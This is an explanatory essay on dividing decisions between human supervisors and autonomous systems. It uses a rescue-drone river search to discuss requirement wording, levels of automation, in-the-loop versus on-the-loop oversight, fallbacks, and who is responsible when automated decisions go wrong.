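# Dividing decisions between a human supervisor and an AI system: requirements engineering for human-on-the-loop oversight

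## Requirements engineering and a rescue drone as the example

Some AI systems make and carry out decisions on their own while a person watches and can step in. Engineers say this person is "on the loop", whereas a person "in the loop" has to contribute to every decision before it takes effect. Before anyone builds an on-the-loop system, someone has to settle which decisions the machine makes, which the person makes, and when a decision passes from one to the other. This is part of requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system has to achieve.

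A requirement states what a system must achieve, specifically enough that someone can check whether it does. "The drone shall send an alert within two seconds of a sighting" meets this definition, but "The drone shall react quickly to a sighting" does not, because two people can watch the same drone and disagree about whether it reacted quickly.

The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a handbook of accepted practice in software engineering, divides requirements engineering into reaching an agreement about what to build and keeping that agreement up to date. The first part starts with elicitation, in which engineers collect candidate requirements through interviews, workshops and rough prototypes, or by watching the work and sometimes doing it themselves. They consult the people who will pay for the system and use it, regulators, and anyone a successful project might harm. In analysis,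 they look for contradictions, gaps and ambiguous wording. In specification, they record the result. In validation, they check with the people concerned, by review, simulation or prototype, that the recorded requirements match what those people need. Management, the second part, covers everything after that, especially deciding which changes to accept. Real projects repeat these activities several times.

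According to the IEEE Computer Society, most requirements problems come from requirements that nobody uncovered and requirements that readers can interpret in more than one way. Both are especially harmful when a person and a machine share decisions. A missing requirement can leave a decision assigned to neither, and an ambiguous one can lead the supervisor, the person who watches the system at work, to believe that the machine will act when its programmers built it to wait.

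### Goals, software requirements and assumptions about people

Requirements engineers carefully distinguish what the software must do from what should happen in the world. In *The meaning of requirements* (1997), Jackson defined a requirement as a condition on the environment, the part of the world outside the machine. He used "specification" for a narrower statement that lets a programmer build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment.

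The example of a car's automatic handbrake in van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work, shows why the gap matters. The goal is for the handbrake to release when the driver wants to leave. The software can't detect what the driver wants. It can only read the engine speed and control the brake through a signal, so its task is to set that signal to "off" when the reading shows the engine speeding up. For this to achieve the goal, the designers have to assume that the sensor works, that the brake responds to the signal, that the engine speeds up only when someone presses the accelerator, and that a driver who wants to leave will press it.

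Van Lamsweerde writes the reasoning as what engineers call a satisfaction argument:

SPEC, ASM, DOM ⊨ REQ

SPEC stands for what the software does, ASM for the assumptions, DOM for facts that hold regardless, such as physical laws, and REQ for the goal. The symbol ⊨ means that if everything on the left is true, the goal follows. If one assumption is false, the goal can fail even when the software does exactly what its programmers intended. For example, on a hot day the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so the handbrake releases even though the driver doesn't want to drive off. Van Lamsweerde suspects a similar cause behind an Airbus A320's landing accident in Warsaw. The braking logic may have relied on the wheels turning whenever the plane moves along the runway, but a plane can slide on a film of water while its wheels stand still.

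Van Lamsweerde uses the term "expectations" for assumptions about people. The designers rely on them, but the software cannot enforce them. Written procedures and staff training make the expected behaviour more likely but do not guarantee it. A system with a human supervisor depends heavily on expectations. A typical one is that the supervisor will answer an alert within 20 seconds.

Authors use the word "requirement" differently. Jackson and van Lamsweerde use it mainly for the goal in the world and call the software's part in achieving it a "specification", while the IEEE Computer Society uses the terms "system requirements" and "software requirements". The terms "system goal", "software requirement" and "environment assumption" avoid this confusion.

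### A sentence pattern for requirements

Most people who write requirements write ordinary prose, and few of them have any training in it. In 2009 four engineers at the aircraft-engine maker Rolls-Royce proposed a light remedy. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, kept plain English but fixed the order of the clauses and gave a few words a set function. The best-known pattern is for a response to an event:

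> When *trigger*, the *system* shall *response*.

One of their examples, slightly reworded, is that when the aircraft commands continuous ignition, the control system shall switch on continuous ignition. The system can detect the trigger at its boundary, and an observer can check the response.

Other opening words mark other kinds of requirement. "While" introduces a state that must hold, "where" an optional feature, and "if … then" an unwanted event such as a fault. A requirement with no opening word applies at all times. Writers can combine the patterns, and must when the same event calls for different responses. For example, a command for reverse thrust should deploy the thrust reverser while the aircraft is on the ground, but in flight the control system must block it.

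Mavin and colleagues gave unwanted events their own pattern because, in their experience, early requirements often leave them out. They tested the rules by rewriting one section of an airworthiness regulation for engines and counting eight kinds of fault, including ambiguity, vagueness and untestability, before and after. The new version had no faults of five of these kinds. Because they did the rewriting themselves, on one short document, the count is weak evidence of how well the method works elsewhere. They recommend the method for high-level requirements and do not claim that it suits every level of a design.

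### The river search

The rest of the discussion uses the example of DroneResponse, a system for emergency services in which several drones work together under human supervision. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, describe how it would search a river for a person in the water. They developed the scenario with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana, through interviews, design sessions and early field tests. It is written as a use case, a step-by-step account of how people and a system reach a goal together. The use case describes a design rather than a real mission, because Agrawal and colleagues had modelled the interactions between people and drones but had not yet built them into the working system.

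The use case's preconditions are that the drones carry cameras, firefighters have marked the stretch of river to search, and one victim is in that stretch. Two people have supervisory roles. The drone commander oversees the drones and is the supervisor in the sense used above, and the incident commander directs the whole rescue.

| Step | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The drones take off and fly their search patterns; a screen shows the position and state of each | Drones and central software |
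| 4 | Each drone runs its camera images through a vision model | Drones |
| 5 | One drone detects the victim with a confidence above a preset threshold | Drone |
| 6 | That drone raises an alert and switches to tracking; the drone commander checks the images and confirms the find | Drone, then drone commander |
| 7 | The drone commander confirms the tracking | Drone commander |
| 8 | The incident commander, on word from the drone commander, confirms the sighting and sends the rescue boat | Both commanders |
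| 9 | The drone commander checks the tracking drone's battery and recalls all the other drones | Drone commander |
| 10–11 | The rescuers arrive, and the drone commander recalls the remaining drone | Rescuers, drone commander |

*Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) concludes that emergency services now routinely use drones and machine learning, based on an exercise that trained 23 drone teams from agencies and voluntary organisations in Florida and Missouri. In that exercise, AI classified damage to buildings and roads from aerial images. In the river search, where someone may be drowning, the model's output also changes what a drone does next.

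### What the vision model returns

Step 5 depends on the vision model, a program that detects objects in an image. DroneResponse has used models such as YOLOv3, a neural network, according to *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021). For each object, such a model returns a position, a label such as "person", and a confidence score. The score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the label is to be right. The software compares this score with the threshold. If the designers have set the threshold at 0.8, a score of 0.85 counts as a detection and a score of 0.7 does not. The score is the model's own estimate, so detections with a score of 0.85 are not guaranteed to be right 85% of the time.

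The model learned to tell a swimmer from a floating branch without anyone writing rules for it. Training adjusted millions of numbers inside the network until its outputs matched a large collection of labelled pictures. An engineer who opens the finished model finds only those numbers, with no readable rule such as "a head and two arms make a person". Such a model is called a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but can't read how it gets from one to the other as a set of rules.

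The drone also carries software that anyone with the documentation can follow. A state-transition model records the drone's current state, such as searching or tracking, and lists the conditions under which it may switch to another. The rule for switching from searching to tracking is "score above the threshold", which is easy to read, but the score comes from a model that nobody can read.

Requirements engineers find it hard to write requirements for such components. The research review *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2023) identifies a recurring problem in which engineers cannot state precise requirements for black-box models and fall back on vague or very general ones. Even "pedestrian" is difficult to define for a self-driving car. "Victim in the river" is no easier to define, because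 a wading angler or a member of the rescue crew is also a person in the water.

Newer designs leave more of the decision to models of this sort. In *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) added language models to assess whether an object matters to the search. The drone then does nothing, changes its own plan, requests help from the other drones or leaves the decision to a human. In one example, they gave the language model a picture of a damaged blue bicycle and told it that the missing cyclist rode a red one. The model classified the bicycle as relevant in one query and irrelevant in another. A single picture gives no error rate, but the inconsistency shows why they put checks around the model's advice.

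### The decision at issue

May a drone leave its search and start tracking without asking? Agrawal and colleagues describe two arrangements. In the first, a drone whose score passes the threshold switches to tracking by itself and informs the other drones, and the commander confirms or rejects the sighting afterwards. In the second, the drone has a lower autonomy level, meaning that it may take fewer decisions without asking, and it needs the commander's confirmation before it starts to track. In the sentence pattern from Rolls-Royce, the two might look like this:

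> While the drone has permission to track without asking, when the vision model detects a person with a score above the threshold, the drone shall switch to tracking and alert the drone commander.

> While the drone lacks that permission, when the vision model's score for a detected person exceeds the threshold, the drone shall request confirmation from the drone commander.

A drone that follows a log downstream without asking permission leaves part of the river unsearched until someone notices. If the drone waits for permission, the current may carry a real victim out of view. The length of the wait depends on the commander, who may be watching several other drones. The second sentence is also incomplete, because the scenario does not specify whether the drone hovers over the spot or flies on while it waits, or what happens if no answer comes. An "if … then" requirement would have to specify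 both.

The system goal is that rescuers reach the victim in time. The two sentences above are software requirements, and meeting them achieves the goal only if certain environment assumptions hold: the commander looks at the alert promptly and judges the image correctly, and the boat can get there. The precondition that there is only one victim is another assumption. Step 9 depends on it, because the other drones go home once the commander has confirmed a find. If two people were in the river, this recall would end the search before the second was found. Even with one victim, a mistaken confirmation would end the search before that person was found. In both cases, every piece of software could meet its requirements.

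A written division of this decision has to specify who decides by default, what transfers the decision to the other party, and who is accountable for the result. The drone decides by default in the use case, and the commander does in the low-autonomy version. A confidence score and a permission determine when the decision passes from one to the other, and the commander can change the permission during a mission. The drone acts, a drone commander confirms, and an incident commander confirms again, but the use case does not specify who must account for a search that stopped too soon.

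## What it means for a human to be on the loop

A drone commander may have to approve the drone's switch to tracking, may have a few seconds to stop it, or may hear of it only after the drone has acted. Since the 1970s, engineers have ranked such arrangements on a scale of automation levels, by how much they leave to the machine. A more recent approach is to sort them by whether the decision could take effect without the person.

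### The levels of automation

The scale comes from research on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control the manipulators and sensors of such vehicles from a distance. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992. In slightly shortened form, it runs as follows:

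| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
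| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the human |

In the river search, the low-autonomy drone works at level 5, and the drone that tracks without asking works at level 7.

A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system, so *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can choose a different level for each. For example, an airliner's collision-avoidance system detects a nearby aircraft and works out an escape manoeuvre without help, but it can only advise the pilots to climb. They should start climbing within five seconds, but may ignore the advice if they are certain it is wrong. Inagaki puts this advice at level 4. Both versions of the drone likewise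 collect and analyse images automatically, and differ only in how the decision to track is made.

According to Inagaki, the human keeps final authority only up to level 5. His example of level 6 is a system that stops combat aircraft from hitting the ground. It warns the pilot to pull up, and if the pilot does not react, it takes control and pulls the aircraft up.

Drone researchers call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception". *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2006) describes a simulation in which one person supervised four armed drones. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons, but a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each action so that the person could veto it.

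Experiments have not shown that one of these two levels is better in general. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes a study by Ruff and colleagues in which people controlling several simulated vehicles performed better with management by consent than with management by exception or manual control. But Cummings and Mitchell report that a follow-up study found no difference. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator.

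### The gate and the switch

On the scale, the step from level 5 to level 6 looks like any other. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the human's role changes in kind at this step. They define the two positions by what would happen without the person:

- A human is **in the loop** of a decision process if the process can never produce an effective output without that human's contribution.
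- A human is **on the loop** if the process always produces an output when nobody outside it intervenes, but the human can prevent, change or override that output, or the process itself.

A human on the loop can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself, whereas a human in the loop must approve each action before it can go ahead.

At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects in time. An observer might not see the difference, because in both cases a supervisor looks at a picture for ten seconds and then decides. But if the supervisor doesn't respond, nothing happens at level 5, while at level 6 the action goes ahead. Engineers can test for this by imagining that the supervisor's console is off, or by turning it off during a trial, and checking whether the decision still takes effect.

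Whether the commander's control is a gate or a switch determines which error designers should expect when the commander misses an alert. With a gate, the drone waits for approval before tracking, so a real victim may go untracked. With a switch, the drone tracks until the commander stops it, so it may keep following a log it mistook for a victim.

Baum and Laux present their distinction as an addition to the scale, which still records differences that the test leaves out. For example, people at levels 2 and 5 are both gates, but they do very different amounts of work. From level 7 upwards, the computer gives the person less and less information, and a supervisor who doesn't know about a decision can hardly correct it. At level 10, there is no switch because the computer ignores the human.

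The result of the test also depends on which decision the engineer applies it to. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes only after the driver confirms, which puts the driver in the loop for lane changes. The car chooses its own route around traffic, but the driver can override it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. In an emergency the car brakes too fast for anyone to correct it, but someone may be able to adjust the braking beforehand, for example by changing the distance at which it starts. Baum and Laux also count this earlier adjustment as being on the loop.

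### Before, during and after the decision

Baum and Laux distinguish three timings for a human on the loop. In **synchronous** oversight, a person watches the system at work and can step in immediately. In **asynchronous** oversight, a person reviews what the system has done, perhaps through daily logs or weekly audits, and corrects its future behaviour by changing settings or having the model retrained. In **anticipatory** oversight, a person sets limits before the system acts.

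Oversight is synchronous if the person can intervene before the decision takes effect, however long that takes, and asynchronous otherwise. Baum and Laux therefore count a periodic review as synchronous if the system releases its decisions only afterwards. This example doesn't settle whether the reviewer is in the loop or on it. By their own definitions, the reviewer is in the loop if the decisions stay on hold until the reviewer approves them, and on the loop only if the decisions go out at a set time unless someone objects.

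Anticipatory oversight is hard to separate from ordinary design, since every design choice limits what a system can do later. To distinguish the two, Baum and Laux require that the limits apply to a system in operation, that they fit the particular place where it works, and that someone can revise them after seeing how it behaves. For example, someone who studies a car's braking records and adjusts its braking distance is on the loop, while a braking distance that the manufacturer fixes permanently is a design choice.

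A drone commander can influence the system before, during and after a flight. Before the flight, the commander can decide which drones may track without approval. Agrawal and colleagues suggest withdrawing this permission in weather that the vision model has not been suitably trained for. During the search, the commander can order a drone to stop tracking. Afterwards, engineers can use the commander's corrections to retrain the model.

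### Four versions of the tracking decision

The simplest case is a drone that starts to track as soon as a score passes the threshold. It does this even when the console is off, so the commander is on the loop. Whether this counts as synchronous oversight depends on where the decision ends. The switch to tracking is over before the commander sees the alert, so nobody can prevent it. But if the decision covers the whole period of tracking, the commander can cut it short. A requirement should therefore specify separately who can prevent the drone from starting to track and who can make it stop.

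If the drone needs approval before it starts tracking, it never does so with the console off, and the commander is a gate. But a drone that gets no answer may continue its search, and someone could call that the system's default decision, with the commander as the switch that changes it. Baum and Laux acknowledge that the classification depends on how one marks off the process. The engineer therefore has to test for a precise effect, such as "the drone starts tracking", because "the drone handles a sighting" is too vague.

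A veto window would be a third design, which Agrawal and colleagues do not describe. As a requirement, it might read:

> When the vision model detects a person with a score above the threshold, the drone shall alert the drone commander and, unless the commander objects within ten seconds, switch to tracking.

When a requirement says that the drone will change course "unless the commander objects", the commander is on the loop and can object before the drone does so. Replacing that phrase with "if the commander approves" would mean the drone needs approval before changing course. A reader could easily miss this change of wording in a long requirements document.

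The last case is a commander who looks at the alert, agrees with it and does nothing. If the system requires a confirmation, doing nothing blocks the decision, so the commander is a gate. If it doesn't, the commander's silence has no effect on this decision. Baum and Laux still consider the silence valuable, because an attentive commander would have stopped a wrong decision. This is difficult for engineers because the mission log looks the same whether the commander reviewed the alert or was on the phone.

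A person's position can change within minutes. In the use case, the drone commander is on the loop when a drone starts tracking. But the rescue boat leaves only after the drone commander reports the sighting and the incident commander confirms it, so both are in the loop for that decision.

Baum and Laux say that a human who is on the loop for a process can also be in the loop for a single outcome by intervening in it. For example, when a tracking drone's battery runs low, the other drones choose a replacement among themselves, and the commander can overrule them. If the commander assigns a different drone, that drone is tracking only because of the commander, who is therefore in the loop for that outcome. This is one reason being on the loop can carry the same causal responsibility as being in the loop.

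### What a fallback does to the supervisor's position

A fallback is a rule that passes a decision the system would normally take to the human, or replaces it with a safe default action. Suppose the drone tracks by itself when the score is 0.8 or higher, passes the decision to the commander when it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and ignores anything lower. The commander is a switch at a score of 0.85 but becomes a gate for this one decision at 0.7, because the drone cannot start tracking until the commander answers. The commander is still watching the same drones on the same screen and may not have expected the request.

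An override also makes the commander necessary for a single outcome, but the commander chooses to step in, and the drones' own decision would otherwise have stood. With a fallback, the commander has no such choice, and if no answer comes, there is no decision to track.

Taken literally, Baum and Laux's definitions do not cover a process with a fallback. The commander is not in the loop, because the drone can track without approval when the score is high. The commander is not on the loop either, because the process would then have to produce an output whenever nobody intervenes, and at a score of 0.7 it waits. A requirements engineer can resolve this by treating high and medium scores as two separate processes, much as Baum and Laux treat lane changes and routing separately, and applying the test to each branch of the rule.

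A fallback, like any request for confirmation, needs a rule for what happens when the commander doesn't answer, and that rule can change the commander's role. If the drone goes back to searching after 20 seconds without an answer, tracking still requires the commander's approval. If it starts tracking after 20 seconds, the commander only has that time to veto it, even if the screen displays "approval requested".

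Developers of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, use similar arrangements. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common ones. In the first, the agent waits for approval before every action that might have serious consequences, so the human is a gate. In the second, the agent works alone until it meets a trigger such as sensitive data, an irreversible step or low confidence, and then asks for help, so the human is a fallback. In the third, the agent acts and a person reviews the result. If the agent cannot save its changes until the review is over, the reviewer is a gate only for saving them.

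### Other meanings of the same terms

Agrawal and colleagues call their whole system "human-on-the-loop", although some of its drones need approval before they track. This fits the definition in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), which is based on how often the human is involved. A human in the loop influences most or all of a system's decisions, while a human on the loop supervises and usually does not have to intervene. By this definition, a commander who had to approve one in ten of a drone's sightings would be on the loop. The definition is convenient for describing a whole product, but a designer can't use it to determine what happens when nobody answers a request for approval.

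Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2017), in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, tried out both in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight in a game about a radioactive cloud. Players on a university campus had to evacuate targets, working in pairs assigned by planning software. In the on-the-loop version, the software sent its plan directly to the players while headquarters monitored it. In the in-the-loop version, headquarters had to approve the plan first. Fischer and colleagues also use the terms more loosely, for whether the software or the human is leading at a given moment. From their recordings of the game, they suggest that the in-the-loop design may work better when something unforeseen happens.

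Other authors extend the loop beyond the running system. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) includes requirements, design, development and governance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) counts people who label data as humans in the loop, while Baum and Laux consider only systems in operation.

*Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) adds "out of the loop" for systems that have to act faster than a person can, such as driver assistance that overrides the driver to avoid a collision. It also discusses "human-in-command", a European Union expert group's term for people who set the conditions under which a system may operate. Baum and Laux would place many of these people on the loop, as anticipatory supervisors.

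### Approving and overseeing

A commander who clicks "approve" on every request without looking at the picture is in the loop, because no drone tracks without the click, but catches no mistakes. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts Baum and Laux's definitions, concludes that an approval step people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

Baum and Laux reserve "overseer" for someone prepared and positioned to monitor a system consciously and intervene when necessary, so that the AI's risks fall substantially. They read Article 14 of the EU AI Act as demanding effective oversight in this sense. They also hold that overseeing is always an on-the-loop role, which is partly a matter of definition. A commander who examines every picture and rejects the logs seems to be a counterexample, because he acts as a gate and clearly reduces the risk. Baum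 and Laux would reply that this commander has two roles, one inside the process and one outside it.

The separation is still useful because the two roles involve different work. Approving means judging one picture at a time. An overseer should also notice that one drone has reported nothing but logs for half an hour, or that another has reported nothing at all, and be able to change the threshold or call the drone back. A commander busy with a queue of requests may have no time for this.

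When one person has both roles, Baum and Laux see conflicts of interest and a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Taking part in the decisions keeps a person engaged and familiar with the system, but they can lose the distance they need to criticise it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that users of AI agents are in this position when an agent asks them to approve its next step. They want the task done, and they are also supposed to check how the agent does it. In the river search, the drone commander confirms the sighting and then recalls the other drones. The commander is also the person best placed to notice if the confirmation was wrong.

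Working with a system for a long time can also make a supervisor's judgement less independent, though less obviously. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care doctor who oversees a system that warns of dangerous changes in patients. Over time, the doctor has learned to assess risk the way the system does, even when overriding it. The doctor is still on the loop, but is less likely to notice what the system misses.

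Baum and Laux propose two remedies, neither of which removes the conflict completely. One is to give some of the oversight to other people, who look at patterns across many decisions or check that the organisation follows its rules. The incident commander in the use case cannot provide this independent check if they have only the drone commander's report. Someone who reviews every confirmed and rejected sighting after the mission could, but too late to help the person in the water. The other remedy is to have the system show when the supervisor's judgement differs from an independent source. For example, a second drone could film the same spot from another angle, and the screen could warn the drone commander if the second drone's model found no person there.

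## What it means to be responsible for a decision

Suppose the drone commander confirms a sighting and recalls the other drones, and the rescue boat then finds only a log. Investigators will ask who was responsible for ending the search too early. "Responsible" can mean three things, and the answer may differ for each.

Role responsibility is the set of duties assigned to a person or component. The commander had the duty to check the picture. Causal responsibility is how much a person or component contributed to the outcome. The vision model contributed a high score, and the commander contributed a confirmation. Accountability means having to answer for the outcome, for example to the victim's family.

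*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates different senses of responsibility with a scientist who carries a glass tube of poison through a laboratory. A fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, and the poison kills several colleagues. She caused their deaths, but she does not deserve the blame she would deserve if she had dropped the tube on purpose. Either way, she had a duty to keep the laboratory safe, for instance by checking the tube for cracks.

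A requirements document can assign duties in advance. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022) call this forward-looking responsibility in *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*. They compare it to planning a picnic, with Alice in charge of transport and Bob in charge of food, and add that whoever assigns a task should check that the person or machine can do it. Nobody can assign causal responsibility in advance, because it depends on what the person and the machine actually do.

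A person's duties can therefore exceed their influence. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) gives three reasons: the person may lack the authority to act, the system may be too opaque to control, and chance factors in the machine and its surroundings may mean that even a person with full authority can change little.

A drone commander could easily end up in this position. She is allowed to reject any sighting, but if she receives only a small, blurred picture and a score of 0.93, she has little basis for questioning the model's result and will probably confirm nearly everything. She still has the full duty to check and must answer for every confirmation, although her causal responsibility is close to zero.

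### The responsibility gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual, which specifies how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because users don't expect candles to explode.

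Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that learn during use. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. The vehicle then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle based its decision on data it collected on Mars. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, so society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

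This argument applies only partly to the river drone. Its vision model does not learn during a flight, so the developers can test the same model that the drone will use. But the model is still a black box. The developers might learn from tests how often it mistakes logs for people, but not which log will cause the next mistake.

Matthias considers the obvious remedy of having an expert check each of the machine's decisions and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for a program that diagnoses lung cancer, because the program is meant for places without an expert. He argues that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. Human-on-the-loop supervision is a weaker version of this remedy. One commander watches several drones because there isn't a commander for each, and she can't check everything they film.

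### Four kinds of gap

For Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Matthias describes only a gap in culpability, meaning that nobody deserves blame. They add three others. Applied to the river search, the four look like this:

| Gap | What is missing | Example in the river search |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame because they intended, foresaw or could control the harm | Nobody could have predicted that this log would score 0.93 |
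| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to others | The commander can tell the family that the score was high, but not why |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | The fire department bought the model from a company that keeps its workings secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The developers regard missed victims as the fire department's problem |

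These gaps need different remedies. A tool that explains the model's scores might help the commander answer the family, but the fire department still could not publish what the company keeps secret. A law that makes the manufacturer pay for every accident would compensate victims without giving them an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it "solutionism" to hope that one technical or legal measure will be enough.

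They also deny that machine learning is the only cause of these gaps. Large bureaucracies produced gaps in culpability long before machine learning, because so many people contributed to each decision. A gap in active responsibility exists before any accident, while the developers are still at work, so requirements engineers can address it by writing down who has to prevent which harm.

### The reply that people remain answerable

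Several philosophers dispute that there is a responsibility gap. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI creates too many responsible people rather than too few. He separates having to answer for a harm from deserving blame for it. In his view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong.

His main example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Nobody should punish the driver, but he can't treat the death as none of his concern. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. An apology and "I did my best" may be enough.

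Kiener argues that if software drives the lorry, many people are in the driver's position, including the engineers who wrote the software, the testers, the users and the designers of the alerts. In the river search, they would include the people who selected the training pictures, set the threshold and decided how many drones one commander should supervise, as well as the commander herself. The difficulty is then how to deal with so many people who owe an answer.

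*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly distinguishes a responsibility gap, in which even a perfect investigation would find nobody responsible, from the "problem of many hands", in which several people are responsible but it is hard to establish who is responsible for what. The capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge in 1987, in which nearly 200 people died, is an example of the second. A crew member had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had built an unstable ship.

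Others accept that there are gaps in blame but do not consider them a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's argument that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. They reply that engineers know what reasonable precautions are for a bridge, but that what counts as reasonable for AI is still disputed. Some would settle the matter by law. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* replies that if society needs a new law before it can hold anyone accountable, there was a gap before that law.

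Much of the disagreement depends on what one expects of a responsible person. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace it to older disputes about responsibility, especially about the importance of reactions such as resentment. Kiener's argument for a duty to answer is convincing, but it doesn't show that anyone is to blame, and he acknowledges that most philosophers do not count his kind of answerability as genuine moral responsibility. Answerability is also of little use to the family if nobody can find the people who must answer. A project that relies on it has to record who chose the threshold, who approved the training data and who set the number of drones per commander.

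### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people often blame the person closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person protects the technology by taking the blame for it, despite having had limited control over it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which remained full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but others had designed the control room, and the plant's management had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged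 pipe.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver, who had been looking down, might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

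Rules can create a moral crumple zone before any accident happens. Elish describes how regulators certify an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the certification provides no way to attribute the failure to the combination of pilot and autopilot. Nobody has to decide to blame the pilot, because the rules leave no one else to blame. This is why Elish considers a moral crumple zone to be more than a scapegoat.

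The operator is not always blamed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed that no dose had been delivered. The public learned of the overdoses almost two years after the first one, and by then months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are most likely to become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little control over, right after a highly publicised accident.

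Her evidence consists of a few well-known accidents and their press coverage, so it shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), the robotics researcher David Abbink describes experiments at the university that also support the pattern. In simulated accidents with automated cars, participants held the driver responsible even when they knew that the driver could not reasonably have intervened. Abbink proposes that a person's responsibility should be proportional to their ability and authority to control the system.

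The drone commander could easily become a crumple zone, because her confirmation is the last entry in the log before the drones turn back. The log may not record that the picture was blurred or that four other alerts were waiting.

### Measuring the human share

Applying Abbink's rule requires knowing how much influence the supervisor has. Douer and Meyer's ResQu model (short for "responsibility quantification") expresses this as a number between 0 and 1, based on how well an observer who knows only the machine's output could predict the final outcome. A score of 0 means the observer can always predict the outcome, so the human adds nothing, while a score of 1 means the machine's output doesn't help predict it at all, so the outcome is entirely the human's.

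The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For a variable *Z* with several possible values, it is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of each value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about *Z* that remains, on average, for someone who already knows *Y*. If *Y* is the machine's classification and *Z* is what finally happens, the human's share is

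Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Take a machine that sorts pictures into "person" and "no person" and gives each answer half the time. A human makes the final decision and departs from each answer in 5% of cases. For someone who knows the machine's answer, the remaining uncertainty is

H(Z|Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

The departures in the two directions cancel out, so the final decision is still equally likely to be "person" or "no person", and H(Z) is 1 bit. The human's share is therefore about 0.29. This is far more than the 5% of decisions the human changed, because entropy rises steeply as soon as an outcome stops being certain.

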